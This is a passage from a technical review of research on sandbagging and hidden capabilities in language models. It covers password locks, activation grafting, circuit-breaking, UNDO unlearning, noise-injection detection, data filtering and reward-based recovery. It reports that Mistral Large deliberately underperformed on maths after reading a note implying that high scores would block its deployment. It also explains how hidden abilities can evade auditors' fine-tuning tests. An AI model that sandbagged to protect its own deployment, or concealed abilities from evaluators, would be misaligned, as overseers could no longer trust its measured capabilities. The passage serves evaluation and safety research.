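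These reasons are convincing for the large gains, but they don't explain the cause. Training repeatedly on a few examples may disrupt the link between ordinary prompts and weak answers, whatever the examples contain. A rise of a few points would then be little evidence of the demonstrations' quality. Training a second copy of the model for equally long on the same number of weak answers would show how much of the rise comes from this disruption.

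The effect also matters for weak imitation training itself, because training on more weak answers doesn't always lower a model's performance further. A short, repetitive run on a small sample could reverse some of the drop in performance caused by a long, varied run. It is unknown whether this happens when the original data doesn't include a half with the password.

### Locks present from the beginning

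All these locks were added late, to models that had already learned the task or something close to it. Jain and colleagues had found that fine-tuning often makes superficial changes that further training can easily undo, so the quick recoveries might be due to the locks being added late and might not generalise to other hidden capabilities. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built small transformers with 18 million parameters and locked some of these models from the start of training.

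The model had to learn 32 functions and apply sequences of them to four digits. In one example, fn3 turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and fn5 turns that into 0 0 7 9. The weak source replaced 16 of the functions with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If fn5 is one of the 16 and fn3 is not, the weak source's final answer is 0 9 0 7. When a problem uses two randomly chosen functions, both are intact about a quarter of the time, so the weak source answers about a quarter of these problems correctly and makes systematic errors on the rest.

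Some models trained on the two-part locking dataset from random initial weights, while others learned all 32 functions before training on it. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. Among the models that learned the functions first, those trained on 200,000 locking examples were harder to unlock than those trained on 12,500. Every model eventually regained the strong behaviour after a small number of demonstrations.

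A model trained to imitate weaker behaviour resembles the second group because it answered strongly by default before that training, which suggests that its abilities would be easy to recover. However, the second group also kept practising all 32 functions when given the password, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier default from that of the practice. The effect of the larger locking dataset suggests that the amount of weak training matters even when practice protects the ability.

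In the preliminary results, weak sample unlocking appeared faintly, if at all, in one small model that was locked late, and did not appear in the small models locked from the start.

### Resetting one coordinate

Demonstrations show that a locked ability can return but not where in the network the lock sits. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, unlocked models without changing any weights. They ran a locked model on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and recorded its activations at the last token. In each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length one. They then edited the activation h at every position while the model ran without the password:

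h′ = h − (h · v) v + t* v

The number h · v says how far the activation lies along v. The edit removes that component and puts a fixed value, t*, in its place. Since v has length one,

h′ · v = h · v − h · v + t* = t*

and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The value of t* is the average coordinate along v when the password is present, which Le and colleagues call the honest reference. It is the same for every question, so the edit can't pass on the answer to any of them.

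The edit worked best in a few well-chosen layers. A search selected up to five, adding at each step the layer that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to those it gave with the password. Editing every layer in the upper two thirds of the network often did worse. In Llama-3-8B it recovered 45% of the gap, compared with 100% for the selected layers.

Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuning on correct answers recovered 90–103%. Editing along a random direction or adding random noise to the weights recovered almost nothing. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find a usable direction, and a direction from school science also unlocked the ability to answer questions about hazardous biology.

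Earlier attempts at steering had mostly failed on such locks. Hofstätter and colleagues had added a vector to the activations, which moves the coordinate by a fixed amount without bringing it to a particular value. Le and colleagues explain the difference by describing the lock as a gate with a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. As they moved it from one value to the other, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply, and reached its midpoint after about 61% of the distance. That corresponds to a coordinate of

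−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31

Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29% of the distance (28/96), so the gate stays mostly shut. In repeated runs on this model, zeroing recovered 34% of the gap on average, but the results varied widely. In the 32B model, zeroing recovered 6% and grafting recovered 94%. In other models, such as Gemma-2-27B, zeroing was enough.

Locks based on imitating a weaker model seemed to behave differently. For a programming task, Le and colleagues trained models to give a reference solution after the password and to imitate the small model TinyLlama-1.1B without it. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three code models. But setting the coordinate to zero also recovered 92% and 95% in two of them, so unlocking them required no target value beyond the threshold. Le and colleagues describe these locks as "largely additive", meaning that the weak behaviour came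 mostly from a removable component.

This is suggestive evidence about weak imitation training, but it comes from only three models, and in the third, zeroing recovered just 51% on average and varied widely between runs. The task changed along with the type of lock, from picking a letter to writing a program, so the weak targets may not be the cause. Zeroing also opened some of the multiple-choice locks. In Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, grafting recovered only 39% of the gap in programming and lowered the model's score with the password by 22 points.

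The way Le and colleagues trained their locks may also have made them easy to unlock. They used low-rank updates to the attention layers, whereas training all the weights to imitate weaker answers might spread the change more widely. They acknowledge that their method works only for a static lock, which a fixed edit can reverse. The method failed on models that had undergone circuit-breaking, a form of training that scrambles the activations behind unwanted answers.

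Grafting depends above all on having a reference for estimating the direction. When Le and colleagues took directions from models instructed to underperform and applied them to models locked by fine-tuning, they recovered almost nothing, so an auditor can't reuse a direction from a different kind of case. When they estimated the direction without using the password, recovery on questions about hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. A model trained only on weak answers has no password that could provide this reference, so Le and colleagues suggest using a few successful answers or a separate reference model instead. A developer who kept the original checkpoint could record its activations, though nobody has shown that a direction found this way would restore the trained model.

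In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) edited a different part of the network, the attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. Their method finds heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when a model underperforms, and trains small adjustments to those heads alone. It reached about 52% accuracy on two password-locked Mistral models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations reached only 18% to 39%, but putting five solved examples in the prompt reached 58% and 51%. Such a prompt had failed on Greenblatt and colleagues' maths lock, so results from one password-locked model may not hold for another.

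### What carries over to a model with no trigger

The number of demonstrations needed to unlock a model is the result least likely to apply to other cases. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their models can hard-code a simple rule, giving strong answers after the password and weak ones otherwise, while other hidden capabilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. One good demonstration may work so well on a locked model because it only has to change which part of the rule the model follows, and training a model only to imitate weaker behaviour doesn't teach it such a rule.

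The researchers also expect hidden capabilities in realistic models to be less *salient*. Their locking data trained the strong behaviour directly, so it may have stayed relatively probable even without the password. They conclude that eliciting good answers may take many more examples when those answers are less salient, and that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging. A model that scores low only because it learned from weak answers is closer to an ordinary elicitation failure. But its strong behaviour was once its default on every prompt, which might make that behaviour more salient than a skill it had seldom used. The password experiments can't show which effect is larger.

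Some of the methods apply to other models better than the numerical results do. Demonstrations with long answers are a sensible first test for any model, because they require few resources and each contains a lot of information. Testing on subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover helps distinguish a recovered ability from newly learned material.

If ten good demonstrations don't unlock a password-locked model, experimenters know that they need a better method, because the password shows that the ability is still there. A model trained only on weak answers has no password, so the same failure could mean that the ability is gone or that the method is too weak. Taylor and colleagues had this problem with two models that were not supposed to underperform. Fine-tuning had lowered the models' scores on the hacking puzzles by about ten points as a side effect, and the researchers left these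 cases out of the exercise because they could not reliably verify that a capability was truly lost.

Greenblatt and colleagues propose more realistic password-locked models for future work. The strong behaviour could be one that the original model shows only occasionally, or one that emerges from several simpler skills without direct training. The strong model could also write the weak answers when instructed to be incompetent, which would make them easier to imitate. All these versions would still train the model on strong behaviour, or on the skills from which it emerges, alongside the weak answers.

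Jain and colleagues' experiments resemble weak imitation training more closely because they had no trigger. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out that most of that work trained a model on one task and then retrained it on another, such as counting a different letter, whereas a password lock pairs weak and strong answers to the same task. Weak imitation training also uses a single task, but without a trigger. Researchers could test whether the trigger matters by training two copies of one model on the same weak answers for the same number of steps, and also training one copy to give strong answers after a password. If both copies then recovered equally fast from the same demonstrations, the password results would be a fair guide to models without a trigger. If the copy trained only on weak answers recovered more slowly, the difference would show how much practising strong answers had preserved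 the capability in the other copy.

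## Removing a capability by damaging the weights

Training a model to imitate weaker answers changes what it outputs but can leave the underlying computation intact. A developer can also damage that computation by adding random noise to the weights, pruning (setting some weights or neurons to zero), or training the model until its activations on certain inputs become useless. These methods lower a score because the model can no longer carry out some step. Other scores usually fall too, because many tasks depend on the same weights.

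The effect of noise on a single neuron is easy to calculate. If the neuron computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and each weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the result is off by a random amount with standard deviation

σ √(x₁² + … + xₙ²)

Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 to each weight of a neuron with 100 inputs of size 1 produces an error in the neuron's weighted sum with standard deviation 0.1. The error depends on the size of the inputs, not on the neuron's function, so the noise disturbs every task that uses the neuron.

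Machine unlearning tries to remove a chosen ability while keeping the rest. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied one such method to a model with 300 million parameters that could do basic arithmetic. The method trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on multiplication and division problems, while continuing to train it on addition and subtraction. Ten training steps cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. At a learning rate about three times higher, accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 4.5%. The method lies somewhere between damage and imitation, because it trains the model towards a target, but one that no real source of text would produce.

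### Matching a model that never learned the ability

The same researchers ran an experiment very close to weak imitation training. They pretrained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. In a parallel experiment, one model learned all four arithmetic operations and the other learned only addition and subtraction. The second model of each pair, which Lee and colleagues call an oracle, never had the ability in question.

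They then trained the capable model to reproduce the never-capable model's probabilities for every next token, using both Korean and English text in the language experiment and all four operations in the arithmetic experiment. The loss fell almost to zero, so the two models behaved nearly alike. The training used no trigger and included no strong answers to Korean text or to multiplication and division. It was also more thorough than ordinary imitation, because the capable model learned from the whole distribution at each token instead of one sampled answer. The training was also intensive. In the language experiment, the capable model made a full pass over the mixed text at the learning rate used in pretraining.

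To see whether the ability was still there, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 500 steps on the Korean or arithmetic that the never-capable model had missed. They used about 8 million tokens of Korean, or 2 million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English. They tried ten learning rates and compared the best result at each step. At every learning rate, the model that once had the ability regained it much faster than the never-capable model learned it.

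Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, a randomly initialised network, on the same outputs of the never-capable model. It too came to match those outputs, but it learned Korean or multiplication about as slowly as the never-capable model. The two students had the same teacher and ended up behaving alike, so the first student's head start must have come from its initial weights. Shared skills can't explain the head start, because the never-capable model in the arithmetic experiment could also add and subtract.

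This is good evidence that a capability can persist without a trigger, and it includes the control that the password experiments mostly lacked. But the models had only 100 and 300 million parameters, and half of the first model's pretraining text was in Korean, which is far more practice than most abilities get. The weak source was also unusual. A model that has never seen Korean can do little more than guess at it, whereas a real weak model has its own methods and systematic mistakes, which a student may have to build new computations to copy. Relearning was faster, but over millions of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough. Part of the head start may have come from surviving pieces of the ability, such as good representations of Korean words, rather than the whole ability.

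### Copying the outputs into new weights

Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have a never-capable model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearned models as teachers. Besides the method that trains for uniform guessing, they tried gradient difference, which lowers the loss on material to keep and raises it on material to remove:

L = L_keep − L_remove

The third method pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction whenever the model processes the unwanted material. All three methods suppressed the ability, but each resulting model relearned it quickly.

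The researchers then distilled each unlearned model (the teacher) by training another network (the student) on its output probabilities. The student had the same design but random initial weights. It learned what the teacher still did well, but it relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model pretrained on data without the unwanted material.

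Distillation has this effect because only the teacher's outputs enter the loss. A computation that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects its outputs can't influence the student. When the student is the strong model itself, its old computation can remain in its weights because the loss compares only outputs.

A poor teacher gives its student weaker protection against relearning. In arithmetic, the method that disrupts activations left its model with 62% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. Training towards uniform guessing resulted in 80% and 1.3%. The student of the model with disrupted activations relearned multiplication and division faster than the other students, though still more slowly than its teacher. Lee and colleagues attribute the student's faster relearning to the teacher's less favourable starting point.

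A developer who must be sure that an ability is gone could likewise train a fresh network on weak targets, instead of training the strong model on them. This would take a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained their student models for as many steps as the original models had in pretraining. But the procedure needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering the data requires a decision about every document.

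### Unlearning, noising and distilling

To lower the cost, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher rather than from random weights. They call the procedure UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It has three steps:

1. Suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities to keep, or has made one pass over the pretraining data.

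The damage in the second step follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the copy is intact, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. Most of the experiments used β = 0.1. If α is 0.6, a weight of 0.50 that draws a noise value of −0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.188. Most of the change in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone could also be effective.

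They measured robustness on a scale between the suppressed model and a model pretrained on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

P is performance on the removed ability after an attempt to relearn it. If P is 70% for the suppressed model, 20% for the filtered model and 30% for the UNDO model, robustness is (30 − 70) / (20 − 70) = 0.8.

More damage gave more robustness and took more training to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with damage, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For multiplication and division, useful protection began only at about α = 0.55. This may be because shrinking all the weights by the same factor preserves their proportions, so a computation may survive a good deal of shrinking. The value of β mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as pretraining from scratch on perfectly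 filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. At α = 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic experiment.

The damage in the second step is untargeted and harms both English and Korean. Their outcomes differ only because the teacher's outputs contain the information needed to rebuild English but not Korean.

If the repair is too short, the other abilities don't come back either. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Limited computing power meant they could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After damage and repair, it scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25% at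 α = 0.6, which is no better than random guessing among four options. At α = 0.25, the model resisted relearning better than it had after unlearning alone. But the trade-off between this resistance and the loss of general knowledge was only about as good as with competing methods, whereas UNDO had a clear advantage in the small models. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair and expect that companies with more computing power and the original data would do better, but they haven't tested this.

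### Circuit-breaking

Damage can also be targeted. Circuit-breaking disrupts a model's activations on selected material and keeps its activations on other material unchanged. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers even when a user gets around their training to refuse.

The method compares the activations of the model in training, h_new, with those of a frozen copy of the original, h_old. On harmful text, the loss is

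L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this loss pushes the new activations away from the old ones until they have nothing in common along that direction. On harmless text, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖

At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α (1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α (t/2T) L_retain

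where α is now just a constant. Training begins with all the emphasis on rerouting and ends with the two parts weighted equally. Only a low-rank addition to the weights changes. No part of the loss mentions an answer the model should give on the harmful text, and this is the main difference from imitation. A circuit-broken model often produces nonsense at the point where a model trained on weak targets would give a fluent but poor answer.

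The second loss limits the side effects. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit-breaking cut compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten test conditions that included strong attacks. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. So when a model scores poorly on one task and normally on others, someone may still have disrupted the computation behind the low score.

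A model with low compliance may still have the ability, and models that combine circuit-breaking with a password lock make it possible to check. Hofstätter and colleagues introduced such models as a harder test for elicitation. Le and colleagues built their own version from Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested their grafting method, which sets an activation's coordinate to the value it has when the password is present. Grafting had recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock, but it recovered −11% on the circuit-broken version, leaving the score lower than before the edit. Setting the coordinate to zero also failed, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%.

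The capability was still intact, or "gated, not destroyed", as Le and colleagues describe it. With the password, the model scored within four percentage points of the original model's best score, and removing the low-rank addition restored the plain password lock.

They also tested whether the edits failed because they changed only one coordinate. They fitted a map that turned the locked activations into close copies of the unlocked ones. Along the direction that controlled the plain lock, the remaining error was only 0.01, but accuracy hardly changed. They attribute this to the rerouting acting again in later layers each time the model runs, which undoes a fixed edit made earlier.

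Le and colleagues nearly missed this failure because of how they measured recovery. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text was 35%.

The fine-tuning result is the most troubling part for a model with no password. An auditor who saw fine-tuning recover less than a fifth of the gap might well conclude that the ability was gone, which would have been wrong for this model. Weak imitation training has nothing like the rerouting loss, so there is less reason to expect it to produce such resistance. But a developer could add circuit-breaking afterwards, and a test designed for simple redirection would then miss the remaining ability.

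### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Random damage can also help to diagnose a low score. Noise should lower the score of a model that is already doing its best. If a model is holding back, noise may disrupt whatever holds it back before it ruins the ability, and the score then rises. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They add noise to the weights with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, repeat this for five random draws, and compute an improvement ratio:

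φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any noisy copy. The ratio can't fall below 1, because the range includes zero noise.

The ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 when Tice and colleagues asked models to do their best, and between 1.18 and 10.3 when they told the same models to answer badly. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password, and about 1 with it. A simple classifier given only the ratio told the two kinds of model apart with 96% accuracy, even for models left out of its training.

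Tice and colleagues also tested a case in which the model was not told to fail. Mistral Large read a developer's note in its working files which implied that a good score in mathematics would prevent its deployment, and it solved only two thirds of 30 school problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Luck is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. If each copy had solved each problem independently with probability 2/3, its chance of solving all 30 would have been (2/3)³⁰, or about 0.000005. Even among 500 copies, the chance of a perfect score would have been about 0.3%.

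A rise in score after adding noise to the weights has one major advantage over a rise after fine-tuning, because noise can't teach the model the task. Information about the correct answers enters only when the tester picks the best copy, and a choice among 500 copies conveys at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. That is enough to select a copy that scored well by luck on a small test, but not enough to supply a skill.

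However, the ratio can overstate how much ability returned, because some of the models followed the instruction to answer badly so well that they scored below chance. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the score without noise was under 10%, and random guessing on a question with four options gives 25%. If noise made a model that scored 9% answer at random, its score would rise to about 25%, a ratio of 2.8, without any of its ability returning. This can't explain the results on school mathematics, where the model has to work out a number, but it may have inflated many of the multiple-choice figures.

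Later tests were much less favourable. Le and colleagues added noise to the weights of their eleven password-locked models and recovered at most 3% of the gap in any of them, and usually nothing. They don't state how strong the noise was, but the scores suggest that it was weak. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the gap was 98 percentage points, so the locked model answered at most 2% of the questions correctly. Noise strong enough to scramble its answers would have raised the score to about 25% and closed nearly a quarter of the gap. The noise closed none of the gap, so it probably left the answers unchanged.

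Whether noise worked also depends on the measure. In Qwen3-8B, noise recovered 3% of a 90-point gap, or 2.7 points. The locked score was at most 10%, so the improvement ratio was at least 12.7 / 10 = 1.27, which is higher than for any honest model that Tice and colleagues tested. The same small rise would therefore count as failed elicitation when measured by the share of the gap recovered, but as successful detection when measured by the improvement ratio. With 100 test questions, the rise was about three answers. The eleven failures show that noise doesn't reliably restore a hidden ability, but they leave some doubt about whether stronger noise would have detected the locks.

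A third set of tests is the most relevant to weak imitation. After their auditing exercise, Taylor and colleagues added low-rank noise to Cedar and Oak, 70-billion-parameter models trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model unless a trigger was present. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied more within each group than between the two groups. The highest ratio was about 1.25, whereas models that had only been told to underperform typically reached about 2. Scores often rose a little after noise even when the trigger was present, so the test couldn't distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to elicit a model's best performance.

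This pattern makes sense if noise disrupts an instruction to fail more easily than an imitation learned over many training steps. A prompted model has to keep the instruction in view, work out or guess the right answer and then avoid it, and noise can interrupt any of these steps. A model trained on weak targets has the weak answers built into its weights as its normal behaviour. If it was trained without a trigger, it also has no conditional mechanism for noise to disrupt. Noise may still expose a strong ability after weak imitation training, and a large rise well above chance would be hard to explain in any other way. But the absence of a rise is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Tice and colleagues warn that the test works only if noise harms the underperformance more than the ability, and that difficult tasks may depend on more fragile abilities than school mathematics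 does.

### Abilities the model never acquired

If a developer keeps the relevant text out of pretraining, the model has no hidden ability to find. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted models that lacked specialised knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in two stages. The first searches documents for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on the subject. Over 90% of documents pass at once because they contain too few of these terms. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist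 caught, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining.

A model can score 46% on the public question set that the researchers used by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that scores each answer separately without showing the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

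The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. An attack that applied trained disturbances to the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores on the version of the test without visible options. The researchers therefore suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

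O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit-breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data, then fine-tuned both this model and the models trained on filtered data on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken model's knowledge soon returned, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models this knowledge, it must have uncovered knowledge that the circuit-broken model still had. This seems to conflict with the resistance to fine-tuning that Le and colleagues saw, but the two studies differed in their models, the amount of training and the role of the password.

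Researchers could also repeat Lee and colleagues' matching experiment at a larger scale, using the filtered and unfiltered models of equal size that O'Brien and colleagues have released. These are nearly 70 times the size of the models in the Korean experiment. Researchers could train the unfiltered model to reproduce the filtered one's outputs, fine-tune both on Wikipedia text, and see whether only the unfiltered model regains the knowledge. This would still test only factual knowledge. A reasoning skill is harder to filter out because no list of terms identifies the documents that teach it.

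A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still use information about it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the models still don't possess the knowledge, because the prompt supplies it. Adding circuit-breaking made the filtered models much worse at using such passages, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

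O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false facts about the removed subject, in addition to filtering it out of the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the subject so that the facts were wrong, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. The models later learned the true facts slightly more slowly, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the papers were still about biology and helped the models guess which options looked plausible. Weak targets are also wrong answers on the relevant subject, so training on them might likewise keep a model familiar with material it is meant to stop using correctly.

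## Recovering the capability with rewards

When nobody can write good demonstrations, someone may still be able to score answers. For example, a program can run code against tests or compare a final number with the right one. Reinforcement learning needs only these scores. A developer could lack good demonstrations after training a model to imitate weaker behaviour, if that model was the best source of good answers and the developer kept no earlier copy.

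### How often the model has to succeed

One simple form of reinforcement learning is expert iteration, the procedure in which Greenblatt and colleagues had a model train on the best 64 of its 640 answers per round. They broke ties at random. If each answer is correct with probability p, the average share of correct answers among the 64 is roughly

min(1, 640p / 64) = min(1, 10p)

At a success rate of 1%, about 6 of the 640 answers are correct, and they make up a tenth of the training set. If the model learned to match that set, it would be right 10% of the time in the next round, producing enough correct answers to fill the whole training set.

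At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance of even one correct answer in a round is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^640 ≈ 0.06

In the other 94% of rounds, the model trains on a random selection of its own wrong answers, which has no systematic effect at first. Over 50 rounds at this rate, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 96%. That answer would make up only 1/64 of the round's training set, but this share is 156 times the model's usual success rate, so a single correct answer could start a recovery if the model generalises from it.

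Models with the same average success rate can differ in how much they learn from rewards. A model that solves each problem 1% of the time supplies about six correct answers per round, and so does a model that always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest. Rewards reinforce only what the second model already does reliably, so its score rises only if that training carries over to other problems.

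Other algorithms have the same limitation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is better than average and the problem has no effect on training. With eight answers per problem, about 8% of groups contain a correct answer when the success rate is 1%, but only 0.08% do when it is 0.01%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning patterns provide no learning signal.

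*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training with rewards can't reach answers whose initial probability is exactly zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the limit is how many answers a developer can sample.

### Rewards on password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their password-locked models with rewards alone, without using the password. They ran expert iteration for 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trains on the pairs where one answer scored higher. The loss for a pair is

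L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, p_ref the probability under a fixed reference model, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. At a success rate of p, exactly one of the two answers is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). Of 1,100 pairs, about 352 are usable at a success rate of 20%, 22 at 1% and fewer than one at 0.01%. The iterated version ran for 12 rounds, each using the current model as the reference.

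Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faulty code. Results in maths were worse when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is so bad at competition problems that it left few correct answers to reinforce. When the weak source was a fixed random distribution over tokens, reinforcement learning failed to recover the strong behaviour. In every case, the locking data had trained the model to keep using the strong behaviour when given the password, so these failures happened because training found too few correct answers, not because the model lacked the ability.

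Greenblatt and colleagues had difficulty getting proximal policy optimization, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, to work at all. Graded rewards sped up learning slightly. For code, the graded reward was GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating of the answer, and performance eventually declined because the highest-rated code wasn't always correct.

A short stage of training on mediocre answers made reinforcement learning much more effective. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but still weak, and then trained them with rewards. The demonstrations didn't have to be good, since raising the success rate from 0.01% to 1% is enough to supply several correct answers per round. Ending this first stage earlier than the model's test score alone would suggest worked best.

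These results may be too optimistic for other models. The weak source had itself learned to imitate the strong one, which Greenblatt and colleagues say gave reinforcement learning a signal that might be absent in more realistic cases. After weak imitation training, how often the model answers correctly depends on the weak source's accuracy and on how closely the model copies it. If the source is right 20% of the time, there may be many correct answers to reward, but they may come from the weak source's methods. Rewarding them could then produce a more reliable version of the weak source without restoring the model's original way of solving problems.

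### Rewards after training on another model's text

The forum researchers who studied off-model training in 2026 also tried to repair their degraded student models with rewards. They trained the models with GRPO on Olympiad problems and checked whether any improvement carried over to programming. This training did not consistently restore performance, though the researchers suspect that better training settings would have recovered more.

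Most students still had the ability, since brief training on their own earlier replies restored it. A complete lack of correct answers is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the Qwen student that still found many solutions when sampled repeatedly. The rewards may have strengthened correct answers written in the borrowed style, because those were the answers the students mostly produced, but the experiment didn't test this.

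### Whether rewards add ability

If reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more likely, a model that recovers through rewards must have kept the ability. Otherwise, the recovery may be partly new learning. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities, mostly through experiments on models not trained to perform badly.

Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but its score over 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

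In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined. On a set of competition problems, the original model could, given enough attempts, solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

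*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. Training corrected a small model's usual answer on 29 problems, all of which the model before training solved within 64 attempts. In another small model, much of the early gain came from formatting. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to appear in the required format, but changed much less when format didn't count. Amplifying a few internal features in this model before training, most of them related to layout, raised accuracy with the format requirement to 19.2%. Much longer training raised accuracy without the requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, so training eventually improved more than formatting.

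A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning, which inflates pass@k when k is large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports a benefit from reinforcement learning at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the original model solved. Guessing can't explain that result, but the sample is small.

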